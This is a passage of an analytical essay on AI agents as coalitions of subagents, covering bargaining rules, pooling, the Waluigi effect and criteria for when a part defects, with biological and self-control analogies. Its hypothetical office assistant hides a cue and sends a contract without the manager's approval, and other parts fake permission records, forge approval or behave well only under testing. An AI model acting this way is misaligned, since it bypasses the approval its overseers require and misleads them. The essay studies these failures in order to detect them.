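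Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units. If the second part's payoff were 2(1 − *x*) or 200(1 − *x*), the product would still be highest at one half. For the same reason, rescaling the finishing part's scores wouldn't stop the office assistant from asking, provided that both parts score 0 without an agreement. But the result does depend on what each part gets without an agreement. If the second part could get 0.22 on its own, the product would be *x*(0.88 − 1.1*x*), and the second part would get 60 per cent of the cake. The rule removes the need to compare units, but it requires deciding what happens when the parts fail to agree, which was also a problem for the committee with no pizza.

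The sum has an advantage when the parts will face many decisions. Suppose the cake is equally likely to suit the second part, as above, or the first, with payoffs of 1.1*x* and 1 − *x*. If the parts wait to see the cake and then apply Nash's rule, they halve it either way, and each expects (0.5 + 0.55)/2 = 0.525. If they agree beforehand to give the whole cake to whichever part gets more out of it, each expects 0.55. Maximizing the equal-weight sum leads to this choice both before and after they see the cake. According to *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that the sum is the only bargaining solution with this kind of "time independence" over unknown future problems. Nash's rule would also give each part an expected 0.55 if they applied it once, to the whole gamble, and then kept to the result.

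The two rules also come closer to agreeing when extra cake is worth less to a part that already has some. If a whole cake is worth 30 to each of two parts and half a cake is worth 20, an equal split gives a total of 40, while giving it all to one part gives 30. Maximizing the sum and maximizing the product then both lead to an equal split.

### Giving up independence

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) shows that the parts' utilities can always be rescaled so that the option Nash's rule picks, the one with the highest product, also has the highest sum and the highest minimum. In the cake example, the payoffs become 2*x* and 2(1 − *x*), which add up to 2 for every division. The equal split therefore ties for the highest sum, and it is the only division that gives both parts at least 1.

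His "geometric rationality" turns this into a rule for ranking gambles. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* defines it for an agent with a set of weighted utility functions, which ranks gambles by the weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities. With two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of the product. Such an agent can prefer a coin toss to either of its results. Suppose an indivisible cake is worth 1 to the part that gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either part outright scores 0, but tossing a coin for it gives each part an expected utility of 0.5, which scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. An agent that maximises the expected value of a single utility function never strictly prefers a gamble to all its possible results.

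The rule conflicts with one of the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the *independence axiom*. According to this axiom, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two gambles never changes which is better. Garrabrant's example is a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob may also get a job in California, which would suit him very well and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no scores, but these fit his story:

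| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Product | 6 | 9 | 30 |

The couple choose Boston when Atlanta and Boston are the only options. Suppose instead that there is an 80 per cent chance of the job. If they plan to fall back on Atlanta, Alice expects 3.6 and Bob 8.2, and the product is 29.5. If they plan to fall back on Boston, Alice expects 3 and Bob 8.6, and the product is 25.8. Atlanta gives the higher product because Bob is already likely to do well, so they plan to fall back on Atlanta.

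Once the job has fallen through, only Atlanta and Boston remain. Garrabrant argues that they would still refuse to pay a penny to switch to Boston, because they made a fair plan and intend to keep it. This protects them from the money pump a critic might expect to work on them, but Bob has to accept Atlanta for the sake of a California job that he didn't get.

One reader objected that the couple could have an ordinary utility function if "Atlanta after losing the job" counted as a different outcome from "Atlanta with no job in prospect". That works for any one probability of getting the job. But with the scores above, the couple fall back on Atlanta only if that probability was more than 1 in 9, so the value of "Atlanta after losing the job" would have to change with how likely the job had been. This is another case in which a utility function fits only because the outcomes can be redefined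 to match any choice.

Garrabrant thinks a person could reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences this way. If so, an agent can break the independence axiom because it is fair to its parts rather than because one of them has misbehaved. His rule still follows the parts' preferences where they agree. It avoids Harsanyi's conclusion by dropping the premise that the whole agent satisfies expected utility theory.

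### When the parts disagree about the facts

The discussion so far has assumed that a group's members agree about the probabilities. The economist Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that if they differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group that must maximise expected utility with its own probabilities generally can't respect all their unanimous preferences unless it copies one member.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives an example in which a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour itself. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects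 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from halving it. Both therefore prefer this bet, because each expects to win. No single probability of red would justify the bet, because it yields a total of 30 whatever the colour, while halving the cake yields 40.

Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that an agent with fixed weights could not carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, halving it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − *r*). The agent would need *r* to be at least 2/3 to give Alice the cake when it is red and at most 1/3 to give Bob the cake when it is green, and no fixed *r* meets both conditions.

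The weights therefore have to change, and Critch had already derived how in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). The robot evaluates each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving Bob all of it scores 1.5, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If they had been only 60 per cent sure, the weights would have been 0.3 and 0.2, and the robot would have halved the cake. When everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, which is equivalent to using Harsanyi's fixed weights.

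This rule holds because a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best policy for a particular imaginary problem. In that problem, a weighted coin decides at the start whether the robot is in Alice's world, with her beliefs and goals, or in Bob's. Evidence that fits Alice's beliefs makes her world more probable. So the robot acts like a single expected utility maximiser that is unsure whose goals are right, and it treats Alice's being right about a colour as evidence for her goals, even though the colour has no bearing on them.

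The shift can become extreme. Suppose the office assistant's finishing part believes that the manager approves 80 per cent of renewals, and its permission part believes she approves 50 per cent. After ten approvals in a row, the finishing part's weight has grown about 110-fold (1.6¹⁰) relative to the permission part's. Both parts could have agreed to this in advance, since each expected to gain weight, though an observer might think that the finishing part had seized control. The developer may still dislike the result, because predicting the manager's decisions well is not evidence that contracts should go out without her.

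The argument applies only if the parts know each other's beliefs and still disagree after accounting for them. People often do, but it's less obvious that parts of one network would, particularly if they share a world model, as shards are usually said to. If they share one, they have no disagreement to bet on, and a change in their relative weights needs another explanation.

### Parts as probability distributions

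Applying any of these rules to a network requires defining its parts' utilities. Lee and colleagues define the utility a part assigns to an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They choose logarithms because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. Taking a weighted sum of these utilities and turning the result back into probabilities is called *logarithmic pooling*. This means raising each part's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Linear pooling* instead averages the probabilities.

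Suppose the assistant's two parts both strongly favour asking, but differ over what else they might do. With equal weights and natural logarithms, the finishing part fares as follows:

| Who decides | Rush | Stop | Ask | Finishing part's expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing part alone | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | −0.386 |
| Permission part alone | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | −0.420 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.908 | −0.381 |
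| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.403 |

The permission part's scores are the mirror image, so logarithmic pooling raises both parts' scores from −0.386 to −0.381 by shifting some probability from the options they dispute to the one they both favour. Linear pooling lowers both scores because it amounts to letting each part decide half the time. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one part better off without making another worse off.

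They also prove that two parts with different distributions can't both benefit when there are only two outcomes, even under logarithmic pooling. If one part gives asking a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, the pool gives it about 0.79. Both would like asking to be more likely, so the first part gains and the second loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, the pool lies between them, so each part's favoured outcome becomes less likely and both lose. With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every part benefits. But some collections of parts can't all benefit whatever their weights, and a part can gain from joining a group while one of its own subparts loses.

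These results depend on what counts as an outcome. If the developer merges rushing and stopping into "not asking", both of the assistant's parts become (0.10, 0.90) and pooling no longer gains anything, even though the assistant has not changed.

It is also unclear whether a distribution is an agent. Lee and colleagues take the idea from *active inference*, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to make them happen. But a loaded coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time also has a distribution, and by this definition it favours heads. The coin does not plan, model other parts or protect its influence, which were the signs of a subagent considered earlier.

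This choice of utility also has the odd consequence that a part can score higher if its decisions are less random. The finishing part scores −0.386 when it decides alone, but would score −0.105 if the assistant always asked. A part gains from pooling only if the pool is less random than the part, by enough to outweigh the mismatch between them. Such a gain may indicate a useful coalition, but it could also mean that two noisy predictors have become slightly less noisy.

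Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different components, so the parts are far from unique. They accept that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a model.

### Luigi and Waluigi

The same framework offers an explanation of the *Waluigi effect*, named after a Nintendo character and his villainous counterpart. Some users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. In Lee and colleagues' formal version, "Luigi" is a component that favours good outcomes and "Waluigi" is one that favours bad ones. If Luigi's weight increases but the model's overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, something must offset the increase, and a larger weight on Waluigi can do so.

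Suppose Luigi gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a good outcome, Waluigi gives odds of 1 to 9, and a neutral component gives even odds. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the pooled odds are even. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.3, keeping the pooled odds even requires raising Waluigi's to 0.3 as well and lowering the neutral component's to 0.4.

But Waluigi need not grow if another component can shrink instead. For example, a mildly helpful component that gives odds of 3 to 1 pushes half as hard as Luigi, so cutting its weight by 0.2 offsets Luigi's extra 0.1, and the neutral component takes up the remaining 0.1. The general theorem allows for this. In the paper's simplest case, however, Waluigi is the only opposed component and no other component loses weight. Waluigi can't grow in that case, because the weights must add up to 1. If Luigi's weight rises and no other component's falls, Waluigi's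 has to fall. The earlier example, where Waluigi grows, works only because the neutral component can give up weight.

The argument also depends mostly on the assumption that behaviour stays nearly the same. A developer who strengthens Luigi normally wants the model to behave differently. Fine-tuning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which gives some reason to limit the change, but no offset is needed if the allowed change is large enough.

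Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a given small allowance, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This is plausible if bringing Waluigi out gives the developer an extra direction to push in. The proof assumes that this direction exists and that the developer can find it, which only experiments on real models can show.

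### Should the parts keep a say?

In 2025 Richard Ngo, who co-wrote that paper, proposed a broader theory of *coalitional agency*, in which agents consist of subagents that both compete and cooperate, and those subagents consist of smaller ones. He argues that the usual rule for how such a coalition should act, maximising a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, is too fragile.

Part of his case is that the sum rewards dishonesty, because in general the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask. If the office assistant adds its parts' scores equally, asking permission wins 14 to 10. But if the finishing part claimed that rushing was worth 15 to it instead of 10, rushing would win 15 to 14. The permission part would then have reason to exaggerate too.

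A part that loses out also has reason to leave the agreement. Suppose two parts each want as much cake as possible, and each extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. Maximising a weighted sum then either gives all the cake to one part or ranks all divisions equally. The parts could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would gain nothing by keeping the agreement. The randomised contract between John and David had the same weakness.

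Ngo therefore thinks that subagents should bargain over *how* to decide, since they can't foresee every decision they will face. They should look for *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each subagent does best by following the procedure honestly. His simplest example is for one subagent to cut a cake and the other to choose a piece. He also suggests giving each subagent sole charge of one type of decision, or having them vote. In a fuller version, subagents would trade on a prediction market to settle beliefs, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He reads Critch's result about shifting weights as support for the prediction market, because in both cases influence passes to whoever predicted well.

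Ngo's complaint about honesty applies to other rules besides the sum. Under Nash's rule, the second part could get 60 per cent of the cake by falsely claiming that it could secure 0.22 on its own. Even with cutting and choosing, a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can sometimes gain from an uneven cut. But a part can lie to the others only if it can model them. The planning subagent described earlier could do this, but a finishing shard that just responds to deadlines could not, so the problem may not arise in the assistant.

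Some readers defended combining goals as a weighted sum. One pointed out that an agent that values every slice equally should be willing to risk its whole share for a slightly better than even chance of doubling it. The coalition could then give each cake to whichever member is easier to supply, and both would expect to gain, as in the two-cake example above. Ngo agreed but thought this would fail whenever the bargaining was less than ideal. Each member would want to misstate how easily it can be supplied, and one that learned it would get no more cake would want to back out. Another reader argued that merging agents should want a Pareto optimal deal, and that any such deal maximises some weighted sum. This is right when the members share their beliefs and can make binding agreements, and Ngo mostly doubts that they can make such agreements.

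A more basic criticism is that agents needn't have subagents. A simple chess program searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed function, without parts that negotiate. The same critic defended expected utility maximisation as the standard for ideal agency, and in particular AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but an approximation with separate beliefs and rewards has learned to play a variety of simple games. On this view, a coalition is useful only so far as it helps an agent form accurate beliefs and pursue goals, and further optimisation would turn its members into components of one machine. The critic compared this to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that most people mistake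 for a single jellyfish.

The critic also suspected that coalitions are unstable, because their members might choose a leader at random, producing an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo replied that this is far from Pareto optimal, but that depends on the case. When the cake is worth *x* to one part and 1.1(1 − *x*) to the other, a random leader gives each part the same expected payoff as halving the cake. In the office assistant example, a random leader would rush half the time and stop half the time, giving the parts expected scores of 5 and 4.5, whereas asking would give them 6 and 8.

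Ngo's main reply was that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents become alike only in the limit of optimal planning. A strong chess engine can ignore ordinary chess wisdom because it calculates so far ahead. An agent that plans less well needs a part that can object to a clever plan in its own terms, perhaps only because similar plans have failed before. He thinks agents could become far more capable than people before they can plan in the real world as precisely as an engine plays chess.

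Neither side has proved its claim about the limit or what happens before it. Ngo calls his theory vague and tentative, and accepts that his simplest subagents might be utility maximisers with a very narrow scope. The critic later doubted that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, but remained unconvinced by coalitions. An office assistant plans much less precisely than a chess engine plays, so Ngo's argument gives a developer some reason to let a permission part block a plan that the part can't fully evaluate. The argument doesn't show that the assistant already contains a part that can do this.

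## Judging whether a part works against the whole

A permission part that can block plans protects the firm only as long as the rest of the office assistant doesn't interfere with it. The finishing part might outweigh it, or might keep it from detecting that a request needs approval. In either case, the contract would go out without approval.

### How parts come to work against each other

In the sketch by Demski and Garrabrant described earlier, the instrumental part has a reason to fool the epistemic part because it is scored only on the epistemic part's report of how the world is going. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same argument, thought the bigger flaw was that the epistemic part can't see what the agent is doing. If it could see the instrumental part covering a camera, for instance, it would know not to trust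 the picture.

An epistemic part can also be too strong. Garrabrant described a part whose only aim is an accurate map of the world. It might put small errors into the map to trick the other parts into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable, if necessary by destroying whatever is surprising. He called this "pretty unrealistic", because programmers would have to know how to build a part that pursued the aim they gave it. David Manheim, a commenter, gave more ordinary examples. A self-driving car may not know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour would injure or kill them, but it shouldn't gather data to find out. A medical system shouldn't keep repeating a doubtful treatment to make its estimates more precise.

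A design has *robustness to relative scale* if it still works when one part becomes much more capable than another. Demski and Garrabrant give the generative adversarial network as an example of a design without it. One network produces, for example, fake images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. If one becomes too strong, training can fail for lack of a useful signal. They advise against relying on an agent to outsmart its own intelligent parts unless there is a strong explanation of why it always could. A design without this robustness may still be usable if its designer has good reason to think that the parts are well matched. One reader of *Robustness to Scale*, an essay on the idea, was ambivalent about the requirement because strong empirical evidence is often available. That ambivalence is reasonable for a finished system, but if a system is still learning, earlier measurements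 may no longer hold.

Demski and Garrabrant trace conflicts between an agent's parts to subgoals, pointers and search. A *subgoal* is a smaller task that helps with a larger one. An agent that builds houses might create a part to build stairs, but if that part cared only about stairs, it might use up timber that the roof needed. The part should care about stairs only as parts of houses, but if it had to understand everything about houses, the agent would contain a second house-builder and would have saved no work.

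The part therefore needs a *pointer*, a short reference to the main goal that it can follow without containing the whole goal. It is hard to ask a part to do something without in effect asking it to convince the wider system that it has done so. The system has to judge the part by some measure, and a part that optimises for that measure may satisfy it without doing what was intended. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. For example, if the office assistant judged a part by its record of permissions, the part might learn to produce records whether or not it had permission.

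*Search* matters when nobody knows how to divide a problem any further. Designers then look through many candidates for one that works, as training does, and the one they find may have a goal of its own. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a search for a way to make pizza that finds an optimiser which enjoys kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Those activities help make pizza, but enjoying them is not the same as wanting pizza. Demski and Garrabrant think it may not be very hard to align parts that people design or that an agent creates on purpose. Parts found by search are harder to align because nobody chooses their goals.

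Search may also find a part that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Suppose we need a program that never prints 0, and we can watch it run but can't understand its code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time before they print a 0. To be sure of a randomly chosen program, we would have to watch it for as long as the slowest of these takes to print a 0, and that time grows faster with program length than any computable function. This is a worst case, so the office assistant's months of good service are still some evidence that it will keep behaving well. But the example gives us a reason to examine how the assistant reaches its decisions as well as what it decides.

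### Whether parts need long-term goals

Shah's main objection was that the argument seems to assume parts with long-term goals. When he writes a blog post, for example, he aims for a good post and doesn't usually think about what it contributes to his overall goals. Yet he doesn't recheck every word or make each sentence as informative as possible. This may be because the goal of writing a good post comes with a time limit, or because an unfamiliar strategy, such as checking every word, prompts him to consult his overall goals first. In either case, no part of him is trying to produce the best possible post regardless of his other goals.

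The finishing shard described earlier is like this, so although it might outbid the permission part, it has no reason to disable it.

Demski and Garrabrant partly answer this when they consider using parts that only search for ways to make stairs, without caring about stairs. They worry that a powerful search will find optimisers anyway, and that these will have "a convergent incentive to be agentic", since planning and gaining influence help with almost any aim. This is a good reason not to rely on Shah's limits in very capable systems, but a weaker reason to expect trouble from a part about as capable as the habits Shah uses to write a post.

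Another commenter, who builds machine learning models at work, doubted that mismatches between a part's measure and its purpose usually require new theory. One of these models can only choose which items from a set to show a user, so the commenter argued that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced it. Manheim replied that the mismatch doesn't depend on how clever the part is, because a part that can't receive the full objective will always optimize for something else. Both points can be true, since a narrow output limits the damage from a mismatch without removing the mismatch. But the commenter's reassurance applies best to separate models with known outputs. A finishing part inside a trained network may affect much more than its own bid, and nobody has restricted its output.

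### Defection compared with what?

Whether a part has defected depends on what it is judged against. Demski and Garrabrant combine two benchmarks, the whole agent and its other parts, when they say they want subsystems that fight neither "you" nor each other.

One standard for judging a part is the designer's goal. Under this standard, a part works against the agent when it moves the agent away from what the designer intended, which is often what matters most for safety. But a part that faithfully does what a badly chosen reward taught it would also count as working against the agent, and the standard can't be applied to people or animals, which have no designer.

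If the benchmark is the whole agent's goal, a part defects when it makes the agent do worse by that goal. This test suits a company with a clear objective, but it helps much less with a non-unitary agent, which may have no such goal. A reader's review of Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* includes a toy model of this problem, in which two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. In the model, a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option.

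Suppose both agents toss their coins. Each may think it is playing matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, against an opponent that can anticipate any fixed choice. Tossing is then each agent's best option. But the pair is equally likely to produce any of the four results. No utility function over those results makes this the single best option, because the pair could always do at least as well by settling on the result it valued most. So the pair has no intent, even though each agent does, and it makes no sense to ask whether one of them is working against the pair's goal.

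The remaining benchmark is an arrangement that all the parts would accept. It doesn't require the whole to have a goal of its own, but someone still has to determine which arrangement that is, and the bargaining rules described earlier lead to different ones. The parts might also accept something terrible. For example, both of the assistant's parts could be content to send every contract at once with a forged approval attached.

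The same part can count as misaligned by one of these benchmarks and aligned by another. Suppose training went wrong, and the assistant as a whole now aims only to mark requests as done. One part still cares about real approval. It knows a way to forge the manager's reply and hides it from the other parts.

| | Designer's goal | Goal of the whole | Arrangement acceptable to all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
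| The finishing part outbids the permission part after a deadline | Works against it | Consistent with it | Consistent with it |
| The finishing part hides the need for permission | Works against it | Works against it | Breaks it |
| One part hides a way to forge approval | Serves it | Works against it | Breaks it |

The developer would probably welcome the part in the last row, even though it deceives the other parts, so it helps to have a separate term for each benchmark. A part is *misaligned with the designer* if it works against what the designer intended, and it *defects* if it breaks an arrangement that the other parts could accept.

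### Criteria for defection

None of the authors discussed so far offers a test for defection. The following criteria combine several of their ideas:

1. The part has a goal of its own, as a subagent does. Kulveit takes his standard for this, whether the description helps with prediction, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.
2. The part acts on the decision process, and not only through it. This comes from Demski and Garrabrant's contrast between doing a task and convincing the wider system that one is doing it.
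3. The other parts lose compared with an arrangement that was available. This comes from the work on committees and bargaining.
4. The effect grows as the part becomes more capable relative to the others, which is the concern behind robustness to relative scale.

The second criterion is the most useful for distinguishing defection from ordinary conflict. One commenter on *Subsystem Alignment* compared misaligned parts to middle managers who alter the information that passes through them. A manager who argues hard for a larger budget is taking part in the company's decision, but one who falsifies the sales figures is corrupting it.

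Inside a mind, it is less clear whether a part is working against the whole, because any motive can affect what an agent notices. As Quintin Pope observed, people's values shape which plans they think of in the first place. One test is whether a part's influence would survive if the other parts knew about it. If one part wants to meet a deadline and another wants to get permission first, the deadline is still a reason to hurry when the second part knows about it, but hiding the need for permission works only until that part finds out.

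A case can meet the other criteria but fail the first. Training might leave a network with a habit that weakens one of its parts, even though nothing in the network is trying to weaken it. This is still subsystem misalignment, and the developer still has to repair it, but the habit won't look for a way around the repair as a part with a goal might.

### The office assistant's missing cue

Suppose Friday's request opened with the supplier's name and mentioned in its second line that the terms had changed. This should have given the permission part an activation of 0.7. But the finishing part steered the network's attention away from the second line, so the permission part's activation was only 0.2 and the finishing part's was 0.8. The assistant therefore rushed, and the contract went out.

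When both parts bid honestly, an opening deadline produced the same activations, bids, totals and log as on Friday. The cases differ in why the permission part was so weakly active. In the honest case, it had all the information, and the deadline made it count for less. On Friday, it would have counted for more if the cue had reached it.

With the cue in view, asking would have scored 7.4 and rushing 3, so the assistant lost 4.4 by rushing, measured by the weights it should have had. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related protection against tampering, in which an agent uses its current standard to judge plans to change that standard. With its proper weights, the assistant would have rejected the plan "ignore the second line, then send the contract". The finishing part prevailed because it acted before those weights were in place.

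A single request can't show whether the permission part lost compared with an available arrangement, since it also scores 0 when it loses honestly. We need to compare results over many requests. Suppose a quarter of requests open with a deadline, which leads to rushing, and the rest lead to asking. Without any arrangement, the parts might take control at random:

| | Finishing part's average score | Permission part's average score |
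|---|---|---|
| One part, chosen at random, decides | 5 | 4.5 |
| Honest bidding | 7 | 6 |
| The finishing part always hides the cue | 10 | 0 |

Both parts do better with honest bidding than with a random leader, so both have reason to accept it even though the permission part sometimes loses. The permission part has no reason to accept bidding in which the other side can hide the cue. (If more than about 44 per cent of requests had deadlines, it would prefer the random leader even to honest bidding.)

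The fourth criterion shows why the problem might appear suddenly. The assistant rushes only if the finishing part's activation is above 2/3, so that part has to shift about 0.37 of the activation in its own favour. If it could shift only 0.3, the assistant would still ask and the developer would notice nothing wrong, but with a slightly more skilful finishing part, the assistant would send the contract without asking.

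An honest finishing part can have the opposite effect as it improves. Suppose it found a quick way to reach the manager, which raised the value of asking from 6 to 9 for that part. After a deadline, asking would score 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8 and rushing would still score 8, so the assistant would ask even when in a hurry.

To find out what happened on Friday, the developer could force the network to attend to the second line. If the permission part's activation rose to 0.7 and the assistant asked, the network's failure to attend to that line would explain the action. In the honest case, the network had already attended to everything relevant, so forcing its attention should change little.

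Showing that the finishing part has a goal is harder. Reward might only have strengthened a habit of skipping such lines, because skipping them let the assistant finish more tasks. The developer could test this by moving the cue to the heading, rewording it or putting it in an attachment. If the assistant is acting from habit, it would probably miss some of these versions and let the cue through. A planning subagent would try to hide the cue wherever it appeared. More training on unusual requests may be enough to correct a habit, but with a subagent the developer would also need to cut off its influence over what the permission part receives.

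One way to do that is to have something else check for the cue. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues for "decoupled" reinforcement learning, in which feedback about a situation comes from a different situation. This keeps a corrupted situation from producing false feedback about itself. Similarly, a separate program could compare each contract with the previous one and send a signal to the permission part if the terms had changed, regardless of what the finishing part had done to the network's attention.

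### A gene that disables its rivals

In biology, researchers sometimes know both the parts and the mechanism. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these elements as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed. One of the best-known examples is the mouse *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17.

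A mouse has two copies of this chromosome and normally passes each to half its offspring. A male with one *t* copy produces equal numbers of sperm with and without it. But as *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains, a poison-and-antidote system damages the tails of only the sperm that lack *t*. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that 90 to 100 per cent of such a male's offspring inherit *t*. Females pass *t* on at the normal rate.

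Mice with two *t* copies die before birth or are sterile, depending on the variant. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that litters fell from about seven pups to four when both parents carried a lethal variant. If the father passes *t* to 90 per cent of embryos and the mother to half, 45 per cent inherit two copies and die, which leaves about four out of seven.

The *t* haplotype clearly meets the last three criteria. It disables rival sperm rather than improving the mouse, so it acts on the process that determines which genes pass to the next generation. It also leaves the rest of the genome worse off than ordinary inheritance would, and the harm grows with the element's power. The share of these embryos that die rises from 25 per cent when the father passes on *t* half the time, as in ordinary inheritance, to 50 per cent when he always does. But a stretch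 of DNA has no goals in the ordinary sense, so it resembles the assistant's blind habit more than a planning subagent. Biologists call it selfish because natural selection preserves whatever spreads.

Other genes can sometimes stop such elements. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a selfish element harms most of the genome, so selection favors suppressing it at many other genes, and suppression will probably succeed because there are so many of them. He called these genes a "parliament of genes". Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations of elements that spread by changing some trait of the organism, such as its ratio of sons to daughters.

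In the basic model, a gene that suppresses a distorter spreads when suppression harms the organism less than the distorted trait does. In one version, a distorter has a strength *k* between 0 and 1. A parent with one copy passes it to a fraction (1 + *k*)/2 of its offspring. The distorter reduces the parent's number of offspring by a fraction *k*/2, while suppression reduces it by a tenth. A distorter with a strength of 0.1 reaches 55 per cent of offspring but reduces their number by only 5 per cent, so a suppressor doesn't spread. With a strength of 0.6, it reaches 80 per cent but reduces their number by 30 per cent, so a suppressor spreads. Natural selection tends to make distorters stronger, so they often pass the threshold of 0.2, above which suppressors spread.

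The average distortion also depends on how much of the genome benefits. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and a fraction *θ* of the genome gains from the distortion, the average distortion over time is roughly *kθ*/(1 − *θ*). Scott and West estimate that about 4 per cent of the genes in human females would gain from a sex ratio biased towards daughters. With *k* = 0.6, the average distortion would then be only 0.025. If half the genome gained, it would be the full 0.6, and the parliament would provide no protection on average.

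Presgraves and colleagues describe a gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are female. *Nmy*, a gene on another chromosome that began as a copy of *Dox*, silences *Dox* and restores equal numbers of sons and daughters.

The *t* haplotype has no known suppressor, although it has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, and up to about 30 per cent of mice in a population carry it. Scott and West's model leaves out elements that gain only by disabling rival sperm, so this doesn't refute it, but it does show that a majority of parts with a reason to resist won't always find a way to do so. *Ancient gene drives* notes that some such elements seem to have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, although biologists often expect them either to take over quickly or to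 be suppressed and disappear. The *t* haplotype doesn't take over because embryos with two copies die. Mating behaviour can also limit the spread of selfish elements. *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* explains that when females mate with several males, carriers of some of these elements father fewer offspring because their sperm compete poorly.

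Scott and West also define their benchmark, the individual's interest, as the majority interest within the genome, so a group of cheating genes can never make up more than half of the genome. This works for genes because most of them gain when the organism reproduces more. It would work poorly for the office assistant, because if training had devoted most of the network to finishing tasks, the permission part would count as the cheat whenever it stopped a contract.

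### Fifty now or a hundred later

Human self-control is harder to judge because the conflicting parts may be the same person at different times. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained many broken resolutions by the way people discount delayed rewards. In a simple version of his model, a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has a present value *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 when delays are measured in days, and someone can have either £50 or, three days later, £100.

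| Days until the £50 | Value of the £50 | Value of the £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

Five days before the £50 is available, the person prefers to wait for the £100. Two days before, the person values the two options equally, and once the £50 is available immediately, the person takes it. This reversal depends on the shape of the curve. If each day of delay removed the same percentage of a reward's value, the three-day gap would always reduce the £100 by the same proportion, and the preference would never change.

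The person who takes the £50 has gone against the earlier plan, but not by corrupting a decision. Both selves know the same facts and use the same formula, but the later one chooses when the money is close. By the second criterion, then, the later self differs from the earlier one but doesn't work against it. It would work against the earlier self if the person had asked a friend to hold the money until the £100 was due, and then invented an emergency to get it back early. However, if the later self never agreed to involve the friend, it could complain that the earlier self had interfered with its choice.

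*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* points out that people try to correct motives that take over only at certain times. Someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday and will try to change. This shows that for most of the week the person wants the Tuesday motive gone, but not that the Tuesday self cheated, unless we let the majority of days decide, as Scott and West do with genes.

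An arrangement acceptable to every self gives a clearer answer. If the choice comes up only once, the self facing the immediate £50 prefers to take it, because it values the £50 at 50 and the £100 at 25. But suppose the same choice comes up every day for fifteen days, and the person will do the same thing each day as they do today. Taking the £50 every time is now worth about 165.9 to today's self, and waiting every time is worth about 166.2. If there are always fifteen or more such choices ahead, even the tempted self prefers a rule of always waiting to one of never waiting.

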